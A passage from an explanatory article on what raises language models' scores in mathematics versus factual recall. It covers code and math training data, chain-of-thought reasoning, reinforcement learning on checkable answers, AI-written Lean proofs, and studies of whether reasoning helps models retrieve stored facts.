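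The kind of mathematical text also matters. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) compares 8-billion-parameter models trained on different collections of mathematical web pages. After 100 billion tokens, the model trained on the best version of the paper's new collection scored 40.6% on MATH, 4.8 points more than one trained on the older OpenWebMath. Zhao and colleagues kept the total amount of mathematical text the same but replaced some of it with examples that set out intermediate steps more explicitly. In relative terms, scores rose by 23% on MATH and 30% on college mathematics but fell by 6% on GSM8K.

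### Does code help with mathematics?

The evidence on code is more mixed. Ruis and colleagues looked at the documents that most raised the probability of the models' mathematics answers. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, supplied about ten times as many of these documents as chance would predict, and other code sources supplied about twice as many. Both were also overrepresented among the documents that most lowered the probability of the models' answers.

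In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, removing code from the training data raised the 5-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score by 7.4 points, or about 2.4 standard errors, but OlympiadBench and GSM8K scores fell slightly. The code also took up space that other text could have used. Without code, MMLU scores were 1.8 points higher for the 5-billion-parameter model and 5.7 points higher for the 1-billion-parameter model.

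However, the researchers removed only standalone programs. They kept pages that mix code with explanations, such as programming questions with answers, and argue that earlier studies credited code with benefits that came from this mixed text. That would fit the large influence of Stack Exchange, where people usually explain their code.

Code may also prepare a model to learn mathematics later. Lee and colleagues first trained 86-million-parameter models on either code or web text, with no arithmetic in either, and then gave both the same short period of arithmetic training. The model trained first on code solved 130 of 200 test problems, while the other solved 26. Zhao and colleagues instead measured the value of code compared with other text in a single mixture. Code could prepare a model well for mathematics and still be less useful than more mathematical text.

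### Stored statements and practised procedures

Even simple arithmetic can depend on both facts and procedures. Lee and colleagues trained their 152-million-parameter model on several types of arithmetic text, including two-step worked examples and isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176. The test problems required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training. When the model had just begun to solve them, they continued its training with one type of text removed.

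When the researchers removed worked examples from the training text, the model solved none of the 200 test problems. It solved 126 when they removed isolated facts, and 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. The worked examples used the same format as the test, so without them the model may have lost the ability to write answers in that format as well as the procedure. The model solved fewer problems without isolated facts than after the random removal, which suggests that these facts also contributed.

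Answers to science questions probably come from both sources too, but none of these experiments traced answers in chemistry or biology. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) offers indirect evidence from tests in which models received extra information along with the question. Plans and strategies generally helped more than definitions and formulas, but definitions and formulas were comparatively helpful on the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

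A high score in history therefore probably comes mostly from stored statements and partly from indirect clues. A high score on mathematics problems with new numbers is better evidence of a practised procedure. An average over several subjects is much weaker evidence of where the correct answers came from. When Zhao and colleagues removed the mathematical text, the 5-billion-parameter model's score in MMLU's STEM subjects fell by only 0.6 points, even though its MATH-500 score collapsed. Most of that STEM score probably came from facts and concepts that the model could learn from other text. The researchers did not report scores for individual subjects, so a gain in biology could hide a loss in college mathematics.

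## What raised mathematics and logic scores when size alone did not?

In 2021, Rae and colleagues thought that size alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in mathematics, and their 280-billion-parameter Gopher scored no better than chance in high school mathematics. Three years later, OpenAI's o1 solved 94.8% of the much harder competition problems in MATH. Training on specialised mathematical text was part of the reason. It also helped a great deal that models began to write out intermediate steps and that developers began to train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

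### Why written steps help with calculation

The five operations in ((7 × 8 + 19) × 6 − 38) ÷ 4 have to happen in order because each one needs the previous result. They give 56, 75, 450, 412 and finally 103. A model that must answer immediately has to do all five in a single pass through its layers. If it first writes "7 × 8 = 56", it can read the 56 on a later pass and then only has to add 19.

Writing out steps adds serial computation, meaning operations that must happen one after another. A model with 80 layers can apply at most 80 in succession to produce one token. If it writes 40 tokens of working before a one-token answer, that answer can depend on up to 41 × 80 = 3,280 layers applied in succession.

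Serial computation grows much more slowly than parameter count, because developers use most of the added parameters to make the layers wider. Gopher had about 40 times as many parameters as the 7.1-billion-parameter model in the same experiment but only 2.5 times as many layers (80 instead of 32). Wider layers can store more facts and do more calculations in parallel, but they don't add steps to the chain of operations.

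William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal analyzed this mathematically in 2024 for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer that answers immediately cannot reliably track arbitrarily long sequences of changes, such as the movements of a ball under shuffled cups. It can do so if it is allowed to write out a number of steps proportional to the sequence's length before answering.

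Size still matters once a model can write out steps. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested PaLM models on GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, after showing them a few solved examples either with or without the working. With 8 billion parameters, PaLM solved 4.9% of the problems when it answered directly and 4.1% when it wrote out steps. With 540 billion parameters, it solved 17.9% directly and 56.9% with steps. The larger model's advantage was 13 percentage points without written steps and nearly 53 with them. Rae and colleagues had measured only the gain from size without written steps.

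### Which questions gain from written steps

Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 published comparisons, from 110 papers, between answering directly and writing out a chain of thought first. Chains of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network), 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. In all other categories combined, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. Even that small gain may come from the extra computation a chain of thought uses rather than from reasoning. A fair comparison would allow the same amount of computation for direct answers.

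Their own tests of 14 models showed a similar pattern, with written steps raising scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 points on MATH. On tests of knowledge, common sense or informal reasoning, written steps brought a statistically significant gain in 59 of 182 pairings of a model with a test. Of those 59, 26 involved MMLU or MMLU-Pro, where most of the improvement came from mathematical questions.

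To see why mathematics gains so much, the researchers separated planning a solution from carrying it out. For GSM8K, each model first wrote its plan as a short computer program. In one version the model then stated the answer immediately, in another it worked through the program step by step in writing, and in a third a Python interpreter ran the program.

The models usually needed to work through the plan in writing to do well, and having a plan did not account for most of the gain. The interpreter generally did better still. Written steps evidently help largely by keeping track of intermediate results, as expected from the argument about serial computation. Many questions about everyday situations gain little because, although they may involve some inference, they rarely require a long series of exact operations.

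### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A long solution gives a model more chances to go wrong. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the model never corrects itself, a 50-step solution has a 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, chance of being entirely right. At 95% per step, the chance falls to 8%. A model therefore needs to make very few mistakes or learn to notice and fix them. Pretraining offers limited practice at noticing and fixing mistakes, because published solutions usually leave out the author's failed attempts.

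Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. For programming tasks, the program runs the code against tests. Training then adjusts the parameters to make successful solutions more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. Nobody has to write worked solutions or grade individual steps, so developers can train on very large numbers of problems. The method suits mathematics and programming better than history essays, which have no simple automatic check.

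The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a version that compares attempts at the same problem:

score of an attempt = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are identical, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

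In January 2025, DeepSeek reported applying this method directly to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The number of parameters stayed the same and the model had already finished pretraining, so neither greater size nor more pretraining text can explain the improvement.

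OpenAI had introduced o1, its first reasoning model, four months earlier. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's AIME scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. The table compares o1 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training. The last column gives the reduction in errors as a share of GPT-4o's errors, because GPT-4o had more room to improve on some tests than on others.

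| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 65.1 | 72% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% | 34.5 | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 | 41% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 | 20% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 88.0% | 90.8% | 2.8 | 23% |

This order of the three sciences would be expected if physics questions require the most calculation and biology questions the most recall. However, GPQA Diamond has only 19 biology questions, compared with 86 in physics and 93 in chemistry. The biology gain has a standard error of about 15 points, so the true gain could be zero or as large as the gain in chemistry. The physics and chemistry gains are more than three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to luck.

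o1 also improved on GPT-4o outside the sciences, beating it in 54 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but the average rose only slightly, so most of these gains must have been modest. When people compared answers to open-ended requests, they strongly preferred an early version of o1 for mathematics, programming and data analysis but not for some writing tasks. OpenAI did not disclose the size of either model or whether they shared the same pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek's experiment does.

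### A large pretrained model and a small reasoning model

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, which did not produce a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a reasoning model whose name suggests it is small.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
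| MMMLU (MMLU in several languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.5 recalled four times as many facts as o3-mini, while o3-mini solved more than twice as many competition problems. Their scores were much closer on science questions, which require both facts and calculation. These results fit the idea that pretraining a larger model mostly improves recall and reinforcement learning mostly improves mathematics.

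But OpenAI did not publish the sizes of these models, the amount of text it used or the details of their training. o3-mini's low SimpleQA score could come from its size, its training text or its reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning seems unlikely to be the main cause, because the reasoning model o1 scored 47%, above GPT-4o.

The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o also fits poorly with a simple division between recall and reasoning. GPT-4.5 scored 24.3 points higher on SimpleQA and 27.4 points higher on AIME, so the larger pretrained model improved about as much in mathematics as in factual recall. OpenAI attributes the model's progress to more compute and data, along with changes to its design and training method. Size was therefore not the only difference, but mathematics scores can evidently rise without training on long chains of thought.

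### Teacher-licensing exams

Many newer models can answer with or without extended reasoning, which makes comparison cleaner because both modes use the same parameters. *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 10,012 questions from exams for prospective teachers in the United States, China and India. These exams cover school subjects and the principles of teaching, so one profession's exams test both calculation and judgement.

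With extended reasoning, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B gained 26.1 points on the mathematics questions in Praxis, the American exam series. It gained only 0.9 points on Praxis pedagogy and lost 2.1 points on the Chinese pedagogy exam. Shorter reasoning on pedagogy does not explain the difference, since the model wrote about 5,800 additional characters per question in Praxis pedagogy and 4,500 in Chinese pedagogy, compared with 3,800 in mathematics.

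Reasoning reportedly helped Qwen3.6-35B in 18 of 20 groups of questions, including a gain of 26 points in one group, but the paper's main results table lists its overall score as 85.2% with reasoning and 85.1% without. Gains in so many groups should have raised the overall score by more than 0.1 points. The table may contain an error, since the closely related Qwen3.5-35B gained 6.0 points overall and Qwen3.6-27B gained 5.2.

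The older Qwen3.5 family, with models from 4 to 397 billion parameters, provides firmer evidence. Reasoning added 4.5 to 10.8 points on foundational literacy and knowledge, and 4.0 to 7.9 points on subject-specific questions. In both categories, the benefit shrank as the models grew. On pedagogical principles, reasoning changed scores by at most 1.3 points in either direction at every size.

Good teaching may depend on judgement that extra steps do not improve, but the grading could also hide some progress. Many of the Chinese questions require written answers, which two language models graded against official rubrics. If these models favour fluent prose, they could give nearly the same mark to a well-reasoned answer and a superficial one.

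Among the leading models, having more parameters did not guarantee a higher mathematics score. Qwen3.6-27B, which can run on a single accelerator chip, scored 100% on Praxis mathematics. Qwen3.5-397B, with about 15 times as many parameters, scored 96.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.7%. But Qwen3.6-27B scored only 82.0% on Indian language arts, where the best model scored 98.8%, and it trailed the best model by 7 to 8 points in Indian science and social science. A fairly small model can evidently master this level of mathematics and still lack a lot of regional knowledge.

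### Does reinforcement learning create reasoning?

Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that a model already produces occasionally. Some researchers therefore think it only makes a model more reliable at using what it learned in pretraining, and does not create new reasoning ability.

Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, helps test whether training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A pretrained model that solves a problem only 2% of the time therefore has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raised p to 60% would make the model far more useful, but the model could already solve the problem before that training.

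In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models trained by reinforcement learning with the pretrained models they came from. The reinforcement-trained models solved more problems with a single attempt at each, but the pretrained models overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made good solutions more likely but reduced the variety of solutions that a model tried. They found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, could instead add abilities that the weaker model had lacked.

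One objection is that a model can reach the right answer by luck. For an AIME problem, 256 random guesses of whole numbers from 0 to 999 would include the answer about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the pretrained models' solutions to hard problems and usually found at least one per problem with sound reasoning, so luck can't explain the whole result. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if another language model judged its reasoning correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME even with many attempts. Their result depends on how well the judging model recognises faulty reasoning.

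Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued that most experiments had stopped too early. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some puzzles, the original model failed in every attempt while the trained one succeeded. The largest gains came on tasks where the original model had been weakest. But on some mathematics tests, the trained model did no better than the original when both had many attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The original had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's solutions, so it may have had little left to learn in mathematics.

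Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an existing ability. Any model with a nonzero chance of producing a correct solution will eventually produce it, so pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. Suppose a problem requires ten separate insights, and a pretrained model has a 10% chance of finding each one. It would solve the problem about once in 10 billion attempts. If reinforcement learning on easier problems raised each chance to 90%, the model would solve this one 35% of the time. The pretrained model could already find each insight, but the ability to combine all ten would be new in practice.

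The gains from reinforcement learning still depend on pretraining. Charlie Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this with artificial problems to control exactly what a model saw at each stage of training. Reinforcement learning extended what the model could do when the problems were just beyond its existing ability. It could also help the model apply a skill in a new setting, but only if pretraining had included at least some examples of that setting.

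DeepSeek's results suggest that the scale of pretraining matters too. After reinforcement learning, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on AIME, while one with 671 billion scored 71.0%. The two also differed in their pretraining text and design, so size may not explain the whole gap. But the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on solutions written by the company's strongest reasoning model. The smaller model evidently had enough parameters for the skill, but its own attempts didn't produce enough good solutions to learn from. A larger pretrained model can help by providing better ones.

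### Proofs of open problems

By late 2026, AI models had gone from solving competition problems to proving famous conjectures. Many of these proofs are in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results, so mathematicians don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof. Lean can also provide an automatic reward for reinforcement learning on proofs, which have no single final answer to compare with an answer key. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned this way and solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

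On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. An internal OpenAI system proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down, in finite time. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version.

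Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI's AI agents found the solution about 88 hours after the company launched the first of them, and that checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI had started after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on the problem for almost a year with AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They published their own results at the same time, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI's model had learned from their drafts.

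Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, then proved the Riemann hypothesis and released the proof on November 20. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how closely the number of primes up to any given size follows a simple formula.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it is correct, on the basis of four checks:

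- **The statement is right.** Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem is exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis.
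- **The proof is valid.** Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, which relies only on set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

These AI proofs involved very different amounts of human help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October release of 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

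Research proofs also depend on knowledge much more than AIME problems do. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. To build it, Claude and Alpöge needed to find relevant ideas across a vast literature and carry out a very long chain of inferences. A model with o3-mini's skill at competition problems and its poor recall of facts would probably have been much less useful.

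## Does reasoning before answering help a model remember?

A model that gives the wrong founding year for a museum may never have stored the year, or it may have stored the year and failed to retrieve it. Both answers count as wrong on an ordinary exam, but a missing fact requires more parameters or more training text, while written reasoning might be enough to retrieve a stored one.

### Testing whether a model has stored a fact

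In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these failures in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another group. To test storage, the researchers gave each model the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name appears. The model then either continued the sentence or answered a question about it, without reasoning first. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's answers to either task were right.

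To test recall, the researchers took the text away and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist, and two asked in reverse for the band that Paterson formed. They counted a fact as recalled only if the model answered each of the four correctly more than half the time. They ran the test with and without reasoning. The table gives the results as shares of all facts, except in the last column.

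| Model | Not stored | Stored, not recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled directly | Direct recall, as a share of stored facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 6% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 24% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 35.3% | 32.8% | 7.4% | 23.6% | 37% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 47% |
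| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 74% |

The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% directly, and reasoning reduced this to 11–12%.

In Google's Gemma 3 family, increasing model size from 1 to 27 billion parameters cut storage failures from 85% to 23%. It also seems to have improved access to stored facts, since direct recall rose from 6% to 47% of them. Calderon and colleagues, who reported these figures, conclude instead that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily access them better. Retrieval failures rose from 13% to 58% of the failures that remained after reasoning, because the larger models had many more stored facts to retrieve.

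The recall test is also much stricter than the storage test. GPT-5 directly recalled 83% of its stored facts when asked in the direction of the original text, 74% when asked in reverse, and 65% when it had to answer correctly both ways. The text may help a model guess, since a paragraph about a Glasgow band narrows down who its bassist could be. The researchers tried to exclude guessable facts, but the true gap between storage and recall is probably smaller than the reported figures suggest.

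The storage test does seem to distinguish facts that a model has stored from facts that it hasn't. In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts that they had apparently not stored.

A much smaller hint can also bring out an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English quiz questions with answers of at least two tokens. Some of these corrections may be guesses, because a model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without having stored the fact.

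To control for guessing, the researchers compared the first token of the right answer with a wrong token that fit the same type of answer and that the model had rated about equally likely. The four models continued more confidently from the right token in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Models therefore often contain some trace of an answer that they fail to produce.

### How much depends on the choice of facts?

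Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have stored, so that they could measure storage even in small models. All the facts came from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which developers commonly use for training. A model that stores nearly all of these facts may not store nearly all facts in general.

In this set, a page's popularity affected retrieval more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 63% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 85% of those from the most-viewed. Poor scores on rare facts, which researchers usually attribute to a lack of storage, may therefore come partly from failed retrieval.

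Results are very different for more obscure facts. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably identify computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They asked about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight in English, and labelled it "known" if at least 75% of a model's answers were right and "unknown" if fewer than 25% were. Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and the language.

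Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, recalled only 17% of these facts when asked in English. The older and slightly smaller Gemma 3 directly recalled 36% of the facts chosen by Calderon and colleagues, even though it had to answer in both directions. The scoring rules differ, but the choice of facts evidently affects the results a lot.

Aijaz and colleagues argue that most of the unknown facts are missing from the models. In 91–98% of cases, none of the eight answers included the correct one. They also trained a simple classifier that could usually distinguish known from unknown facts based on a model's internal activity before it answered. But a fact that a model has stored but cannot recall might produce the same pattern as a missing one. The researchers did not prompt the models with the original text, so their results cannot show how many of the unknown facts the models had stored.

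### A hundred attempts with and without reasoning

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reasoning lets a model recall facts it would otherwise almost never produce. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, all of which can answer with reasoning on or off. Each model answered 2,000 short factual questions 100 times in each mode. The paper compares the pass@k scores of the two modes.

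On factual questions, the gap between scores with and without reasoning persisted as models were given more attempts, and often widened. With many attempts, reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3's score on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of difficult questions. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, the gap should have shrunk with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found when they compared mathematics models before and after reinforcement learning.

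Weaker models gained more from reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that these models are worse at retrieving stored facts directly, which leaves more facts for reasoning to recover. Their measure also uses relative gains, which favor models with low starting scores.

The pattern does not hold for every weak model. Among the Gemma 3 models, reasoning recovered about 4% of the stored facts that the smallest model could not recall directly, compared with 21% for the largest. Developers had not trained these models to reason at length, so Calderon and colleagues prompted them to write out steps. This made the models more likely to produce at least one right answer in eight attempts, but less likely to be right consistently. The difference between prompted and trained reasoning may help explain why Sprague and colleagues, who prompted models for written steps, found so little benefit outside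 mathematics and logic.

### Why would reasoning help with a single fact?

About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified ask for a single fact, so reasoning probably doesn't help mainly by breaking complicated questions into parts. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that the complicated questions gained more from reasoning, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison. They found evidence for two other explanations of why reasoning helps.

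One reason reasoning helps is that it gives the model extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Real reasoning scored 27.9% on nearly the same questions, so meaningless filler produced about three quarters of the gain. Writing the phrase only once helped less than repeating it, which suggests that the model used the extra passes through its layers to search for the answer. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler lowered accuracy.

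The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered wrongly when asked for the 10th king of Nepal without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its own reasoning, leaving out any statement that revealed the answer. It answered correctly again, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across all the questions, a short list of such facts recovered most of the gain from reasoning when the model had many attempts.

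Related facts that a model invents can also mislead it. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Harder questions probably cause more errors in both the facts and the final answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

### When the fact is missing

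Reasoning cannot recover an arbitrary fact that has left no trace in the parameters. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, explain this with information theory. A model without access to outside sources produces its reasoning from the question and its parameters alone. For a fact that the question does not reveal, this means

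I(answer; reasoning) ≤ I(answer; parameters)

where I is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If a museum could equally well have opened in any of 500 years and the parameters contain no clue, the model has a 1 in 500 chance of being right, however long it reasons.

The same study tested 14 reasoning models at several lengths of reasoning. For most of them, longer reasoning produced little or no consistent gain in accuracy, and some gave more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points when it reasoned longer. About 95% of its new errors were on questions that it had declined to answer with shorter reasoning. In one case, it first wrote that an award "maybe" dated from 2005, then invented supporting details and wrote that it was "fairly sure". These results are compatible with those of Gekhman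 and colleagues, because turning reasoning on can help even if extending it does not.

Aijaz and colleagues measured how much reasoning is wasted. On Arabic questions, Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters averaged 1,062 reasoning tokens for unknown facts and 561 for known ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 412 and 210, while a Qwen model used about the same number for known and unknown facts. In every model, at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens for unknown facts led to a wrong answer.

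That last figure is partly circular. A fact counts as unknown only if more than three quarters of the answers are wrong, so most of the reasoning about it must lead to wrong answers. For gpt-oss-120b and the Qwen model, the labels also come from answers given after reasoning, so any fact that reasoning reliably recovers counts as known.

Changing the amount of reasoning gives a fairer test. At its highest setting, gpt-oss-120b wrote 1,420 tokens per answer instead of 73, and the share of facts it recalled rose from 11.5% to 16.1% in Arabic and by less than two percentage points in English. This result is less reliable because the model reached the length limit on nearly half of its attempts at the highest setting. Even so, with about 20 times as much reasoning, it still failed to recall most of the facts.

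### The same fact in different formats

Whether a model recalls a fact can also depend on the format of the question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, through the training of an OLMo 3 model with 7 billion parameters. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the model could produce a fact in one format but not in another that it had learned to handle, which suggests that it does not store each fact once for all purposes. The figure was 50.3% for a model with 32 billion parameters, so greater size did not solve the problem.

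The researchers treated a model as able to handle a format once it got a quarter of the facts right, so some of these failures may reflect difficulty with the format. They found more direct evidence by searching other trained models for small groups of parameters that mattered for one fact in one format. In an OLMo 2 model, disabling such a group cut accuracy on a country's official language by 29–89% in that format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%.

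This effect concerns the kind of task, and changing only the wording of a question may not matter. Calderon and colleagues compared formal and conversational versions of their questions in 104 tests and found no significant difference. The answer format did matter. Most models had more trouble with reverse questions than with forward ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they chose from four options. A multiple-choice exam such as MMLU may therefore reveal facts that a model could not produce unaided.

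Written reasoning seems to help a model move between formats. Elhelo and colleagues disabled the parameters for one format at a time in a Gemma 2 model and asked which countries various landmarks are in. Accuracy in that format fell by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but only by 12–30% when it reasoned first. Disabling the parameters for a different format hurt accuracy more when the model reasoned first than when it answered directly. When reasoning, the model apparently drew on several stored versions of the same fact.

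### Recall that takes several steps

Reinforcement learning, which raised mathematics scores, can also improve recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used it to train models to answer factual questions directly, without written reasoning. Scores rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms, even though the test questions covered different facts from the training questions. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters improved from 30.2% to 46.4%. The original models could usually find the same answers when given 256 attempts, so training had mostly made existing knowledge easier to reach. It brought no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, where the original models were right only about 4–5% of the time.

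Training can also improve how a model reasons about facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling reasoning models to think step by step improved their recall but not their mathematics, which suggests that the models did not use their best reasoning for recall by default. Reinforcement learning on TriviaQA raised scores on that benchmark by 9.9%, but on SimpleQA by only 0.6%.

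Recall and reasoning overlap in these results. Naming the 10th king of Nepal requires a single fact, but the model found it by going through a list in order. The distinction between storing a fact and retrieving it is clearer. Storage depends on parameters and training text, and reasoning cannot supply an arbitrary fact that the model has not stored. Retrieval can improve through reasoning and reinforcement learning, and in the Gemma 3 models it also improved with size. The large gains that bigger models made in history and medicine may therefore come from both storing more facts and retrieving them better.

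## Which subjects do the strongest models find hardest now?

In 2021, Gopher scored 79% in high school US history but no better than chance in high school mathematics. Since then, written reasoning and reinforcement learning have raised mathematics scores far more than scores in most other subjects, but the order has only partly reversed. Mathematics overtook history and law on one major exam by 2024, but it still came last on a set of Brazilian entrance exams in 2026. Models also still make many mistakes on obscure facts and on laws that apply only in one country or period.

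### History and mathematics change places

MMLU-Pro, the successor to MMLU, has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Most questions have ten options, so random guessing scores about 10% instead of the 25% it scores on MMLU. More of the questions also require several steps than in MMLU. Models usually write out their reasoning before choosing an answer, which Gopher could not do on MMLU.

*Reinforcement Inference* (2026) reproduces MMLU-Pro results from 2024 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models. The table compares them with Gopher's results in the closest MMLU subjects. Both columns are corrected for guessing, using (score − 10)/90 for MMLU-Pro.

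| Subject | Gopher on MMLU, 2021 | Gemini 1.5 Pro on MMLU-Pro, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| History (US history for Gopher) | 72% | 62% |
| Law (professional law for Gopher) | 26% | 45% |
| Physics (high school for Gopher) | 12% | 67% |
| Mathematics (high school for Gopher) | −2% | 70% |

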